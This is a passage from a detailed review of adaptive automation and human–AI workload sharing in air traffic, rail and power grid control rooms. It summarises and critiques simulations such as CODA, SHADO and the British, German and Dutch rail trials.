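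Marsman and colleagues also say the assistant should never take over so much work that the air traffic controller couldn't safely take all of it back if the assistant failed. This protects against a sudden breakdown, but it conflicts with the aim of relieving overload. If a sector generates 75 seconds of work per minute, the assistant has to do some work that the controller has no time to take back. Under a strict version of the rule, the assistant could make a manageable workload more comfortable, but it could not let one person handle more traffic than they could manage alone. A control centre that wanted that extra capacity would need another safeguard, such as a colleague who can step in.

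### The final simulation in Madrid

Four air traffic controllers tested CODA in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025 (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). They worked at realistic radar positions and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. In one scenario traffic increased gradually, in another it declined after a demanding phase, and in the third it peaked sharply twice, with medium traffic in between.

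The system they used was simpler than the 2026 design. For technical reasons, the prototype allocated whole flights instead of individual tasks, and it had two levels of autonomy. At the low level, the air traffic controller had to approve each proposal. At the high level, the software assigned selected flights to the AI automatically, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle marked the flights that the AI was handling. The results therefore provide little evidence about the three modes, the veto window or the delegation of single tasks.

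The researchers measured mental states with EEG and other sensors, used questionnaires on matters such as trust and situation awareness, and recorded aircraft movements and instructions in the system's logs.

| Outcome | Result reported by Bonelli |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Conflicts between aircraft | Fewer during peak traffic |
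| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Number of flights handled | No measurable effect |
| Workload and fatigue forecasts | Matched expectations reasonably well |
| Stress and vigilance forecasts | Less accurate, and changed too little |

Bonelli says workload did not fall because the air traffic controllers were still learning the system and had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. More practice would solve the first problem, but it may not solve the second, because operators who remain responsible for what the software does still need to monitor it.

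CODA's own short summary of the validation nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. The summary also covers a concept workshop and an earlier, smaller simulation, which may explain the difference. Bonelli's more specific result is better evidence for the final simulation.

Four participants are too few to settle any of these questions. Even if the assistant had no effect, each person's result would go up or down a little, and all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The workload finding is just as uncertain, because a trial this small could easily miss a useful reduction. The air traffic controllers also knew they were trying a new assistant, which can influence questionnaire answers and perhaps alertness.

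The project combined the three kinds of measurement into one index of how well people and AI work together. Bonelli calls the index a strong indicator of their collaboration, but the project had defined good teamwork as the sum of those same three things. To test the index, researchers would need a separate measure of success, such as how well the pair copes when the AI makes a mistake.

CODA was at an early stage of development, and a trial like this is a reasonable way to find out whether the parts work together. They did work together. The software combined forecasts with measured mental states and allocated flights in a way that the participants found logical, although Bonelli still sees room for improvement in the display. The trial did not estimate how much the assistant improves safety or reduces workload.

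Veyrié and colleagues recommend comparing CODA with fixed modes in further simulations. Those simulations could test who should make the change only if they also included a group of air traffic controllers who delegate flights themselves, using the same display and AI. Both levels of autonomy should appear in every traffic scenario, because the Lingnan results suggest that the better choice depends on whether the workload is rising or falling. The AI should also sometimes handle a flight badly, to test whether people who approved a transfer notice the mistake sooner than people who merely failed to veto it.

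## Spreading work over several people and AI agents

CODA sets its mode according to the traffic, tasks and mental state of one air traffic controller. Most control rooms have several people on duty, and relieving one of them can leave the others with too little to do or more work than before. In the Dutch simulation by Europe's Rail, for example, automating train driving increased the workload of both traffic controllers and network controllers.

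### Moving work to a colleague or to an AI agent

Suppose controller A is busy 85% of the time and controller B 30%. Someone else could do work that now takes 25% of A's time. If B takes this work, each of them spends 3% of their time on coordination, such as agreeing which trains B will handle. If an AI agent takes it, A spends 10% of the time supervising the agent.

| Arrangement | A | B | Both together | Average wait for A's attention |
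|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 85% | 30% | 115 points | 5.7 task lengths |
| B takes the work | 85 − 25 + 3 = 63% | 30 + 25 + 3 = 58% | 121 points | 1.7 |
| AI agent takes it, A supervises | 85 − 25 + 10 = 70% | 30% | 100 points | 2.3 |
| AI agent takes it, B supervises | 85 − 25 + 3 = 63% | 30 + 10 + 3 = 43% | 106 points | 1.7 |

The last column uses the simple queueing formula for one operator. Moving the work to B creates the most total work, but it divides the work most evenly and shortens the wait at A's desk more than an AI agent supervised by A would. The agent saves the most human work but leaves B with as little to do as before. A system that measured only A's workload would count the agent as a success despite B's underload.

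In the fourth arrangement, B supervises the agent. This relieves A as much as when B takes the work. It also gives B more to do, but the extra work is mostly watching, which may not help much against underload. B also has to know A's area well enough to notice the agent's mistakes.

The best choice depends on how busy the controllers are. If every controller is at 85%, none can take work from another, so only the agent can help. On a quiet night, with A at 20% and B at 15%, one of them could run both areas at 35% while the other rests.

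Separate adaptive systems for two operators, A and B, could work against each other. Suppose each system transfers 25 percentage points of workload to the other operator when its own operator reaches 75%. If B is at 60% when A reaches the limit, the transfer raises B to 85%, and B's system sends the work back. The team therefore needs a rule that accounts for both workloads before any work is transferred.

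### Simulating a dispatch centre

A railway can use a simulation to compare ways of dividing work among people and AI agents before hiring staff or buying software. In *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance*, Nneji and Cummings (2024) describe the Simulator of Humans and Automation in Dispatch Operations (SHADO), which they built at Duke University for the US railway regulator. It is a planning tool and does not adjust anything during a shift.

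SHADO is a discrete event simulation, which jumps from one event to the next, such as a task arriving or being completed. For each type of task, the user enters how often it arrives, how long it takes, how long it can wait before it expires and how important it is. The ten standard types include giving a train permission to use a stretch of track, cancelling that permission, issuing bulletins and handing over at the end of a shift. The software draws arrival times and durations at random from the ranges the user entered, simulates a shift and repeats this for hundreds of simulated days.

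Each simulated dispatcher does one task at a time. The user chooses whether dispatchers take tasks in order of arrival, shortest first or by priority. Under the priority rule, essential tasks go to the front of the queue, and nothing can interrupt them.

Suppose a dispatcher starts a ten-minute report at 8:00. At 8:03 a train crew asks for permission to use a track, an essential task that takes two minutes, so the report goes back into the queue. A phone call comes in at 8:04, but the caller hangs up after 30 seconds, and the simulation records the call as an expired task. The dispatcher returns to the report at 8:05 and finishes it at 8:12, after 12 minutes of continuous work.

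Users can also change the staffing. Several dispatchers can share a desk and coordinate through ten-second exchanges, which occur on average every ten minutes at the lower level of coordination and every five at the higher. The higher level takes up about 3.3% of a dispatcher's time, close to the 3 points in the example of A and B, but makes the team more likely to catch errors. A chief dispatcher can help anyone whose workload exceeds 70%.

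AI assistance comes in three forms:

- A backup agent does whole tasks when the dispatchers are unavailable. The user sets its speed and error rate.
- A task assistant shortens selected tasks by 30% or 70% and makes errors less likely.
- A coordination assistant shortens the exchanges between dispatchers.

These effects are assumptions, and the choice between them affects the result. If a dispatcher's workload is 85%, and 50 of those 85 points are tasks that the assistant can shorten, the workload falls to 70% with the weaker assistant and 50% with the stronger one. None of the three forms adds time for supervision, so a user who expects supervision to take time has to enter it as a task.

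SHADO measures workload as the share of each hour that a dispatcher spends on tasks. Nneji and Cummings treat 30 to 70% as acceptable, citing research on overload and boredom as well as Yerkes and Dodson's experiment with mice. The upper limit is reasonable, since a task waits 2.3 task lengths on average at 70% in the simple queueing model. The lower limit only labels hours as too quiet. As Nneji and Cummings describe the model, boredom does not cause errors, and tasks take 1% longer with each hour of the shift however busy the dispatcher has been. SHADO can therefore show that a night shift is quiet but can't estimate how much harm this does, which the Belgian model of fatigue attempts to do.

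### How well the simulation matches real shifts

Nneji and Cummings first entered the same simple cases into SHADO and a commercial simulation program. SHADO's task times were within 4.5% of the expected values, and its task counts were within 8%. This shows that the calculations are roughly right, but not that the model describes dispatchers well.

The study used the dispatch centre of the Rio Grande Pacific Company in Fort Worth, Texas. The centre had two desks, one for 12 small freight railroads and one for a 22-mile commuter line. On weekdays each desk had its own dispatcher in the morning and afternoon. One person covered both desks at night and at weekends.

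The researchers compared six simulated days at the freight desk with telephone records from six real days. The simulated and real hourly workloads did not differ significantly for any shift. The statistical test compares how often each workload level occurs but ignores its timing, which is important.

| Freight desk, morning shift | Recorded on the telephone | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the shift | 34% | 31% |
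| First hour (6:00–7:00) | 25% | 69% |
| Fourth hour (9:00–10:00) | 50% | 20% |

These averages, calculated from the hourly figures in the study's appendices, show that SHADO's total was about right but its peak came at the wrong time. The mismatch is probably due in part to shift handovers, which the simulation included but the telephone records would not. A manager could use such results to decide how many people a shift needs, but not when a second person should come in.

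The researchers also asked the chief dispatcher whether the results seemed reasonable. He agreed that the freight desk was busier than the commuter desk in the morning and that the two were similar in the afternoon. He had earlier estimated that the commuter desk had 75% of the centre's workload. That estimate may have referred to something else, such as the number of train movements, but its conflict with the results he approved suggests that an expert's approval is a weak test.

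### More railroads and more automation

Nneji and Cummings simulated growth by multiplying the work at the freight desk while keeping one dispatcher there. The dispatcher ran out of free time at 36 railroads in the morning, 48 in the afternoon and 96 at night. Nneji and Cummings suggest adding a second dispatcher in the daytime at around 18 railroads, whereas one person could in theory manage 48 or more at night. The night figure leaves out the commuter desk, which the same person also covers, and all the figures depend on new railroads resembling the present ones.

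People can only be added one at a time. If two dispatchers split 18 railroads, each would handle nine, fewer than the 12 that one person handles now. An AI agent or a chief dispatcher who helps only at peak times could add capacity without the need for a full second dispatcher.

In *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations*, the dissertation behind SHADO, Nneji (2019) tested how sensitive the results for railroads and airlines were to each setting. The size of the operation, measured as the number of trains or flights per dispatcher, also had the largest effect here. Shift schedules, environmental conditions and the order in which dispatchers did their tasks had the smallest.

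A second simulation added automatic route control to the commuter desk. It used observations from European signalling centres, where controllers with automation spent less time moving trains and more time planning and communicating. Nneji and Cummings concluded that automation could increase the dispatcher's workload, though not beyond manageable levels.

That conclusion depends on what counts as work. The largest change in the observations was in "miscellaneous" activity, which rose from about 4% of the time to 22%. In SHADO, this category covers things unrelated to the railway, such as smoking breaks. Adjusting the simulated tasks in proportion would lengthen an average break from 5 minutes to about 26. People may well take longer breaks when their work gets lighter, but the simulation counts that time as workload, so the result is poor evidence that automation makes dispatchers busier.

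### Leaving the allocation to software

SHADO shows a planner the effects of a task allocation. Software could also choose the allocation itself and change it during work. Supporters point out that watching colleagues and redistributing tasks is extra work for people who may already be overloaded.

The software needs a model of how people respond to workload, and that model may be wrong. In *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems* (2021), Fisher, Frame and Stevens tested how much this matters by simulating both the allocators and the workers. Two simulated workers shared four tasks: revealing a target, searching for it by eye, searching for it by ear, and deciding whether to act. After every ten rounds, the allocator could reassign the tasks.

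The researchers created five kinds of worker:

| Kind of worker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant | Differs between tasks but never changes |
| Randomly changing | Each skill has a 20% chance of changing after every 30 rounds |
| Capacity-limited | Falls with each additional task |
| Inverted-U | Is highest with two or three tasks and lower with one or four |
| Fatiguing | Falls under load and recovers when the load is light |

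One of the five allocators divided the tasks at random, as a baseline. The second gave each task to the worker who had done it better in the latest ten rounds, and the third used the average over all rounds. The fourth assumed that every worker was capacity-limited, and the fifth assumed that every worker followed the inverted U. The researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 500 times, and each run simulated an hour of work.

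An allocator did best when its assumptions matched the workers. The two that modelled workload did poorly with constant and randomly changing workers. The allocator that used long-run averages was seldom the best but did fairly well with most kinds of worker. Fisher and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between optimal and robust allocation, and attribute it to complexity. A model with more parameters fits chance variation in the data, and each added assumption can be wrong.

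The trade-off does appear in these simulations, but the number of parameters doesn't seem to explain it. The long-run allocator estimated four accuracies per worker, one for each task. The two workload models estimated only two numbers per worker, and their formulas contain nothing about individual tasks. If one worker is good at searching by eye and the other by ear, the long-run allocator will learn this and divide the searches accordingly. The workload models can't represent this difference, so they can only decide how many tasks each worker gets. They failed because they left out differences in skill, which a better workload model could include.

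No allocator did better than chance when workers became fatigued. None modelled fatigue, because the researchers could not reliably estimate its parameters with the tools they had. This is a serious gap for control rooms, where fatigue is one of the main reasons to move work at night. The study also used only simulated workers, who could swap tasks without penalty. A control room that wants automatic allocation should probably start with a simple rule that assigns work to those who handle it well, and add limits on each person's workload.

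### Leaving the decision to the team

Another approach is to show people how busy their colleagues are and let them decide how to respond. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) tested this for airline cockpits in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*. They note that pilots may be reluctant to admit they are overloaded, and that a busy pilot may not notice when a colleague is in trouble.

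The Crew Workload Manager shows each pilot's workload as low, medium or high, with a history of the past five minutes. It gives an alert only when one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low, because sharing a task when the difference is smaller could take more effort than it saves.

Six men, one of them a licensed private pilot, used the display in a cockpit simulator. Each worked with a partner who was secretly a member of the research team. The two shared five simple tasks but could pass only one, radio communication, between them. In each 15-minute trial, the workload became unbalanced several times. If the participant did nothing for 60 seconds, the partner usually offered or asked for help.

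| Measure per trial | Display off | Display on |
|---|---|---|
| Time with unbalanced workload, first division of tasks | 190 s | 125 s |
| Time with unbalanced workload, second division of tasks | 212 s | 161 s |
| Correct offers or requests, with four opportunities | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Incorrect offers or requests | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The display significantly shortened the imbalances and increased correct offers and requests. The rise in incorrect ones was not significant, although Dorneich and colleagues call it significant at one point. Performance on the five tasks did not change. Participants ignored the alerts because they could see the imbalance on the graph. They liked being able to offer help without worrying about disturbing their partner.

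Without the display, participants' reaction time was close to its maximum of about 240 seconds, so they often waited until their partner acted. With the display, they reacted to an average imbalance about 15 seconds sooner. However, the trials with the display always came last, and participants may have improved at sharing with practice, despite long training beforehand.

Two other features made the test easier than real work. The workload levels came from the script that set the tasks, so the display was almost always right. A display based on heart or brain signals would often be wrong, and pilots might stop trusting it. The researchers had also chosen the radio task for sharing because a person can take it over with almost no preparation, but trains are harder to hand over.

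Dutch traffic control has the problem that the Crew Workload Manager is meant to solve. *Value Sensitive Design of Automated Workload Distribution Support for Traffic Control Teams* (Harbers and Neerincx) describes teams in which each controller is responsible for one section of the network. A disruption can overwhelm the controllers of the affected sections while the others have little to do. Colleagues could help but rarely do, because they don't know how busy the others are and overloaded controllers ask for help late.

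One proposal would give each controller an electronic partner that uses estimates of the controller's cognitive load and emotional state and passes some of this information on to the team. Four employees of ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, discussed the idea with the researchers in a two-hour workshop in 2014. They expected the system to help colleagues support each other but to reduce the privacy, trust and power of the controller it monitored.

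Harbers and Neerincx therefore recommended giving different people different information. The controller would see all of their own data and could switch the display off. Colleagues would learn only when to help the controller and when not to disturb them. Harbers and Neerincx found no simple answer for team leaders, who would want more information than controllers might want to give. One compromise was to inform the leader only during a disruption or with the controller's consent.

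This design is more cautious than the cockpit display, and it suits a larger room where many people could otherwise watch one colleague struggle. But a colleague who receives only the message "help A" can't check whether the software is right. The workshop included no traffic controllers or team leaders, so the views on privacy came from three IT experts and a research coordinator.

The later prototype, a virtual assistant, measures workload, informs team members about their own and each other's load, and helps them redistribute work. In *Value sensitive design of a virtual assistant for workload harmonization in teams*, Harbers and Neerincx (2017) report that they built it around the values of insight, helping others and privacy, and that a focus group evaluated it positively. It would take a trial to show whether people move work sooner with the assistant and whether this helps.

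### What coordination requires

In the example of A and B, the 3 points of coordination amount to less than two minutes an hour, and explaining one complicated train could take that long. Dorneich and colleagues note that teamwork adds to the demands of the tasks and probably draws on the same mental resources. The added workload depends largely on three things.

The partners need a shared understanding of the situation. If B takes over A's branch-line trains, B has to know that one of them carries passengers connecting to A's express. Showing both partners the same information on their screens helps, but B also needs to know A's plans, which often don't appear on a screen.

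When people share work with colleagues or AI agents, it always has to be clear who is responsible for each task. Otherwise, a train may get no route. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that when people and AI both act independently, each side has to know who is doing what, when and how, which they say requires two-way communication.

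Partners also have to be predictable. A controller who knows that a partner always holds freight trains for late expresses can plan around this without asking, but if the partner does it only sometimes, the controller has to ask or check each time. A change of partner can therefore change a controller's workload even when the traffic stays the same, which may be one reason the Infrabel predictor includes the partner's characteristics.

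Coordination becomes more expensive as the team grows:

number of pairs = members × (members − 1) ÷ 2

Two controllers form one pair, while three controllers and two AI agents form ten. If everyone in that team of five coordinated with everyone else at 3 points per partner, each controller would spend 12 points on coordination. Dividing the railway into sections keeps this number down because most controllers have to coordinate only with their neighbours. Moving work freely around the room loses some of that benefit.

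For the same reason, using several small AI agents can be of little benefit. An agent that does 12 points of work but needs 10 points of supervision saves the controller 2 points. Three such agents save 6 points, but the controller has to keep track of three more partners.

### Dividing control in rail, power and air networks

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for operating networks, runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its partners include research institutes and railway and power grid operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three ways to divide control, intended for railways, power grids and air traffic.

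| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human control | Gathers and combines information, and may suggest decisions | Carries out every action |
| Joint control | Observes, decides and acts in parallel with the person | Observes, decides and acts in parallel with the AI |
| AI control | Runs simple functions that the person can understand | Combines the functions to do a task, and steps in after a fault |

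They argue that no single division of work suits every task or situation. The division should depend on the circumstances and on what the people and the AI can do.

Their example of the first arrangement is GridOptions, a tool already used in a power grid operator's control room. It forecasts up to 24 hours ahead which power lines may carry too much current and offers several plans for preventing this, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operator chooses a plan and carries it out. Comparing plans takes effort, but the operator can do it hours before the problem arises. The tool thus lets the operator move some work from a busy hour to a quiet one without involving a colleague or transferring control.

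Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to be shown to be reliable and understandable before anyone tries more advanced arrangements with it. That seems wise, because joint control requires more coordination. In one form of joint control, the AI and the operator learn from each other while they work. An AI that adapts to an operator may become more useful, but its behaviour also changes, so the operator may have to keep checking what it will do. In a team, an agent that has adapted to one controller could surprise the colleague who takes the next shift.

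In the third arrangement, the system has to fall back to a lower level of automation after a fault so that people can intervene in detail. If one AI system serves the whole room, every operator gets work back at once. Suppose six controllers are each working at 70% of capacity, including 10 points spent supervising an agent that does 25 points of work. When the agent fails, all six go to 85%, plus the time they need to catch up, and nobody has capacity to help the others. A colleague who falls ill causes a smaller problem because the other controllers are still there. A control room that relies on shared AI should therefore keep enough people on duty to manage without it, at least until they can reduce traffic.

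The project's published results so far are mainly tools and methods. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary of the year to September 2025, lists upgraded simulators for the three kinds of network and a common screen that combines events and AI recommendations. The project also developed AI agents that negotiate under the supervision of a human "director". For evaluation, it defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with procedures for measuring workload and trust. The summary includes no results from trials with operators, so it doesn't show which of the three arrangements best balances their workload.

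*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation of the project's software for power grids, describes work on predicting when an AI agent will fail. This could help with shared failure, because a warning would let a team call in a colleague or take tasks back one at a time, provided it came early enough and false warnings were rare. In February 2026 the project was still testing the components separately and planned to integrate them in April, with further releases up to March 2027.

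## Evidence from rail traffic control

British traffic controllers have used automatic route setting since the 1980s and adjust it themselves. Railways therefore have decades of experience with adaptable automation but very little with automation that adjusts itself.

### Automatic route setting in daily use

Until the 1950s, most British controllers moved signals and points by pulling levers. Panels with buttons then removed much of the physical effort, and screen-based workstations followed in the 1980s. According to Balfe and colleagues, these workstations made it possible to automate more of the decisions.

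In earlier research, the same group found that controllers' physical workload had fallen but their mental workload may have risen, because they had to anticipate the software to control it. For example, a controller may want an express to pass a junction before a freight train but expect the software to send the freight train first. The controller then has to place a reminder on the freight train's signal before the software sets the route, and remove it once the express has passed. A controller routing by hand would only have to set the express's route first.

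Researchers know more about how controllers restrict the software than about when they switch it off. Sobrie and colleagues explain that controllers at Infrabel in Belgium use automatic route setting when the situation is simple and quiet, which suggests that they return to manual control as it becomes complicated. They have good reason to, because the software's algorithms don't cover every circumstance or account for timetable changes made since they were designed. Balfe and colleagues conclude that controllers can't rely on the software's decisions during a disruption.

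Disruptions therefore bring back manual work when the controller is already busier than usual. In an invented example, 30 trains pass through an area each hour. In a normal hour, the software leaves three for the controller to route by hand, which takes 20 seconds per train. During a disruption, it leaves 15, and each takes 40 seconds because the controller has to find a new route.

| Work on routes | Normal hour | Disrupted hour |
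|---|---|---|
| Controller routes every train | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Software routes the trains it can | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

The software saves the controller nine minutes of work in the normal hour and five in the disrupted one. But between the two hours, the controller's work grows by half without the software and tenfold with it. A controller who has been watching for an hour may also need time to find out where the 15 trains are.

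Researchers call automation "clumsy" if it reduces work in quiet periods and becomes a burden in busy ones. In this example, the software is never a burden, but it saves the least work when the controller is busiest.

### Three levels compared in London

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of automation in a simulated platform closure. Each of the six controllers worked the same half hour of the timetable three times, once by hand, once with auto-routes and once with automatic route setting. The order varied between controllers, and the platform closed halfway through each session. All six were men with at least five years' experience at the signal box where the experiment took place. A staff shortage there kept the researchers from recruiting more.

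The simulator scored each session as a percentage by comparing the results with the timetable. A researcher also recorded the controller's activity, including whether the controller watched the screens sitting upright (active monitoring) or sitting back (passive monitoring). The times in the table are averages per 15 minutes across both normal and disrupted running.

| Measure | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
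|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating before the closure (1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload rating after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance score for the session | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Passive monitoring | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |
| Using the trackerball | 389 s | 185 s | 108 s |
| Setting routes by hand | 127 s | 47 s | 16 s |
| Placing reminders | 2 s | 3 s | 14 s |

Compared with manual work, automatic route setting lowered the workload rating by 2.63 points before the closure and by 1.83 points during the disruption that followed. The group's earlier research had found no reduction in workload during disruptions. The experimenters' limits on telephone calls may explain the difference, because automatic route setting doesn't reduce the work of answering calls.

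Controllers performed significantly worse with manual routing than with either kind of automation. The difference between auto-routes and automatic route setting was not significant, and two of the six controllers did better with auto-routes. Auto-routes provided 6.7 of the 9.7 points that automatic route setting gained over manual routing. Balfe and colleagues point out that a railway could get much of the benefit from this simpler aid, potentially at lower cost.

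Scores also varied least between controllers when they used automatic route setting. A review of human factors in railway control, summarised in Rail Engineer, lists greater consistency as one of automation's attractions. The London result supports this only weakly, because it comes from six people. The score may also favour the software, because it measures performance against the timetable that the software uses to set routes.

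The score covered the whole half hour, so it does not show how the levels compared after the platform closed, and adaptive automation depends on that comparison. Automatic route setting may have gained its lead in the first 15 minutes and lost some of it in the next 15.

The observations show that controllers adapted to the disruption even though the level of automation stayed the same. With automatic route setting, they sat back much of the time while trains ran normally. After the closure they sat up, and active monitoring rose to about the same amount as at the other two levels of automation. Balfe and colleagues suggest that controllers regulate their own workload in this way.

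With automatic route setting, controllers spent an average of 365 seconds monitoring passively, but individuals differed widely (standard deviation 273 seconds). Some stayed actively involved, while others sat back or took a break. In the manual sessions, controllers also took short breaks but hardly ever sat back to watch. Passive monitoring therefore seems to be a way of keeping track of the software. A system that treated a relaxed posture as a sign of underload could interrupt a controller who was doing the job properly.

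At all three levels of automation, controllers had to place reminders to protect the closed platform. They spent 14 seconds placing them with automatic route setting, about five times as long as with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues attribute the extra time to controllers' use of reminders to steer the software. Controllers using automatic route setting spent nearly as long on reminders as they did setting routes by hand, which took 16 seconds. The time recorded for reminders probably understates the effort, because the observer could time only the clicks and not the thought controllers gave to what the software would do next.

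The experiment did not measure situation awareness, because there was no validated way to measure it in signalling. It also tested each automation level for only half an hour. A controller who has watched for five hours may respond to a closed platform much more slowly than one who has watched for 15 minutes.

### Whether watching the software is too little work

A rating of 1.77 out of 9 is low, but the London scale had no mark for the right amount of work. In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues used a questionnaire that has one. On most of its scales, people rate their workload from 0 to 200, where 100 is their own optimum.

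Thirteen German traffic controllers operated a simulated electronic interlocking in Berlin. They worked through two scenarios of about 15 minutes each, one with manual and one with automatic route setting, in random order. Their workload was lower with automatic route setting, but it stayed close to the optimum.

The near-optimal ratings suggest that supervising the software for a short time does not necessarily cause underload. But the station was fictional and new to all the participants, so watching it probably took more effort than watching a familiar one. The participants were also young, 25 on average, and the sessions were too short for much boredom to develop. The ratings may therefore not apply to an experienced controller on a quiet night.

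The questionnaire also divides mental workload into taking in information, retrieving knowledge from memory and making decisions. Taking in information contributed more than the other two, especially with automatic route setting. Saving more clicks would do little to reduce this load, but a clearer display of the traffic might. On a quiet night, though, a controller may be better off with the extra work.

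### Automation use and errors in Belgium

Errors are too rare for short simulator sessions to show how automation affects them. Liu, Triantis and Roets therefore used real-world data from Belgian control centres to study how errors relate to workload and to controllers' reliance on automation. Two public summaries of this research contradict each other.

On the lead author's website, Liu and colleagues report that errors are lowest when tasks are mostly manual or mostly automated, and warn about levels in between. This research is also one of three essays in Liu's dissertation, whose abstract says that performance improves with workload and has "an inverted U-shaped relationship with automation usage". A second abstract, for general readers, adds that excessive reliance on automation may reduce performance. The website and the dissertation seem to conflict, because an inverted U means that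 controllers do best with a medium amount of automation, where the website reports the most errors.

The two accounts would agree if the inverted U described errors, since errors would then peak in the middle. But the warning about excessive reliance does not fit that reading. The analysis may also have changed between the dissertation, dated April 2024, and the article in *Safety Science*. The website's description of the article is probably the better guide to the final result, but it is only one sentence long.

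Neither summary includes the number of controllers, the statistical model or the size of the effect, so the direction of the effect remains unsettled. A designer would need to check the full article before relying on it.

The design of adjustable automation should depend on whether errors are highest or lowest when controllers and software share the work. If errors peak in the middle, perhaps because controllers lose track of which trains the software is handling, a system should move quickly between mostly manual and mostly automatic work. If errors are lowest in the middle, it should always leave the controller some trains to route. If software takes over trains one by one as they enter the area, to avoid handing over unfinished work, controllers will spend long periods with a mixture of manual and automatic trains. Depending on the error pattern, that mixture could be the safest arrangement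 or the most dangerous.

### How controllers' choices distort the comparison

Controllers tend to automate when work is easy, so a difference in errors that looks like an effect of automation can come from the easier working conditions.

Suppose automation has no effect on errors, and controllers make one error per 1,000 hours in normal operation and five per 1,000 hours during disruptions. During a disruption, they often route some trains by hand and leave the rest to the software, so many of the hours with mixed automation are disrupted. The table shows invented data for 10,000 hours at each level of automation.

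| Automation | Normal hours | Disrupted hours | Errors | Errors per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly manual | 9,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Mixed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Mostly automatic | 9,500 | 500 | 12 | 1.2 |

In this example, mixed automation appears more than twice as dangerous as either extreme, although it does no harm. It will look safest if controllers instead route everything by hand in the worst disruptions and leave everything to the software at night, when they are sleepy.

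Errors can also change the level of automation. A controller who has sent a train the wrong way may take the next few trains out of the automatic system to sort out the consequences. If analysts compare errors and automation hour by hour, that hour will count as one with mixed automation and an error, even though the error came first.

Analysts can reduce these distortions by comparing hours with similar traffic, delays and times of day. They can also compare different hours worked by the same controller, which removes stable differences in skill between controllers. But controllers respond to information that a log may not contain, such as a driver's warning about a faulty door. If a controller takes back control of a train because of that warning, the hour was already riskier than it appears from the traffic data.

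Better evidence would come from hours when something unrelated to the traffic changed the automation level. For instance, a software fault might force controllers at one workstation to route trains by hand on an ordinary morning, while automation continues at a similar workstation nearby. Or a railway might install the software at different workstations in random order. In either case, a difference in errors would be much harder to attribute to the controllers' choices.

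Research on those choices would also help, because if researchers knew what makes a controller delegate, they could correct for it more accurately. Virginia Tech describes a four-year project, funded by a $2 million grant, on how cognitive biases affect trust in automation and decisions to delegate tasks to it. Related research with two other universities uses Infrabel's control centres to study how people and organisations learn from using automation.

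### Automated driving and the control room

Automating trains can change the work in the control room even if the controllers' software stays the same. In the Dutch simulation that Europe's Rail reported in March 2026, traffic controllers and network controllers worked with trains that drove themselves under a driver's supervision. A network controller oversees the areas of several traffic controllers and reroutes, replans or cancels trains.

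The simulation covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, including Schiphol Airport. Thirteen traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven train drivers took part over seven days. Each day, participants first ran two scenarios with present-day trains. After lunch, they repeated both scenarios with every train under automatic operation.

In the first scenario, trains ran six, seven and ten minutes late and delayed others. In the second, trains ran normally for ten minutes before police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each session.

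| Role | Delays: present trains | Delays: automated trains | Disruption: present trains | Disruption: automated trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Traffic controllers and network controllers gave higher ratings with automated trains. The increase was statistically significant overall (p = 0.01) and in the delay scenario (p = 0.02), but smaller and not significant in the disruption scenario. Drivers' ratings hardly changed.

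The extra work came from a mismatch between the automated trains and Dutch procedures. At present, when a train is late, the traffic controller changes the time at which its route will be set but not its planned times. An automated train follows the planned times, so if a delay makes them unworkable, the network controller has to change them in the traffic management system. This moves the task from the traffic controller to the network controller, and the two have to coordinate in a new way.

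The traffic management system in the simulation did not detect or resolve conflicts. The controllers wanted more help with planning conflicts and found the present arrangement unacceptable for operational use. On a five-point scale, participants' average trust in automation fell from 3.5 before the first session to 3.2 after the last. The plan's precision was also a problem, because the trains ran to the second while traffic control planned in minutes.

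Controllers also saw benefits in automated trains, which reliably make up delays when they can and send back more accurate arrival times. Participants expected this to reduce telephone calls between drivers and traffic controllers, although they noticed no change in the simulation. The increase in workload may therefore come more from poor integration than from automated driving itself. A system that detected conflicts and updated the plan could reduce workload instead.

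The size of the increase is uncertain because the sessions with automated trains always came second. Participants said that knowing the scenarios made those sessions easier, which should have lowered their ratings, so the true increase could be larger. But they also had only brief training in the new functions and were at the end of a long day, which could have raised the ratings. Only five of the 13 traffic controllers knew the area, and none of the network controllers did. Some ratings were also missing, and only nine traffic controllers rated the delay scenario with automated trains.

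Ratings near the middle of a seven-point scale are also far from overload. The simulation can't show whether the extra work led to worse decisions, because technical problems interrupted some runs and the researchers did not analyse performance. Europe's Rail treats the findings as an intermediate result for a system still in development.

Railways automate trains partly to run more of them. Europe's Rail's *BP report from mainline capacity assessment including testing OC* (2026) covers this simulation along with studies of capacity on a Dutch and a Swedish main line. More trains would give controllers more to do, so a railway should consider the gain in capacity and the change in workload together.

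### Underload in the driver's cab

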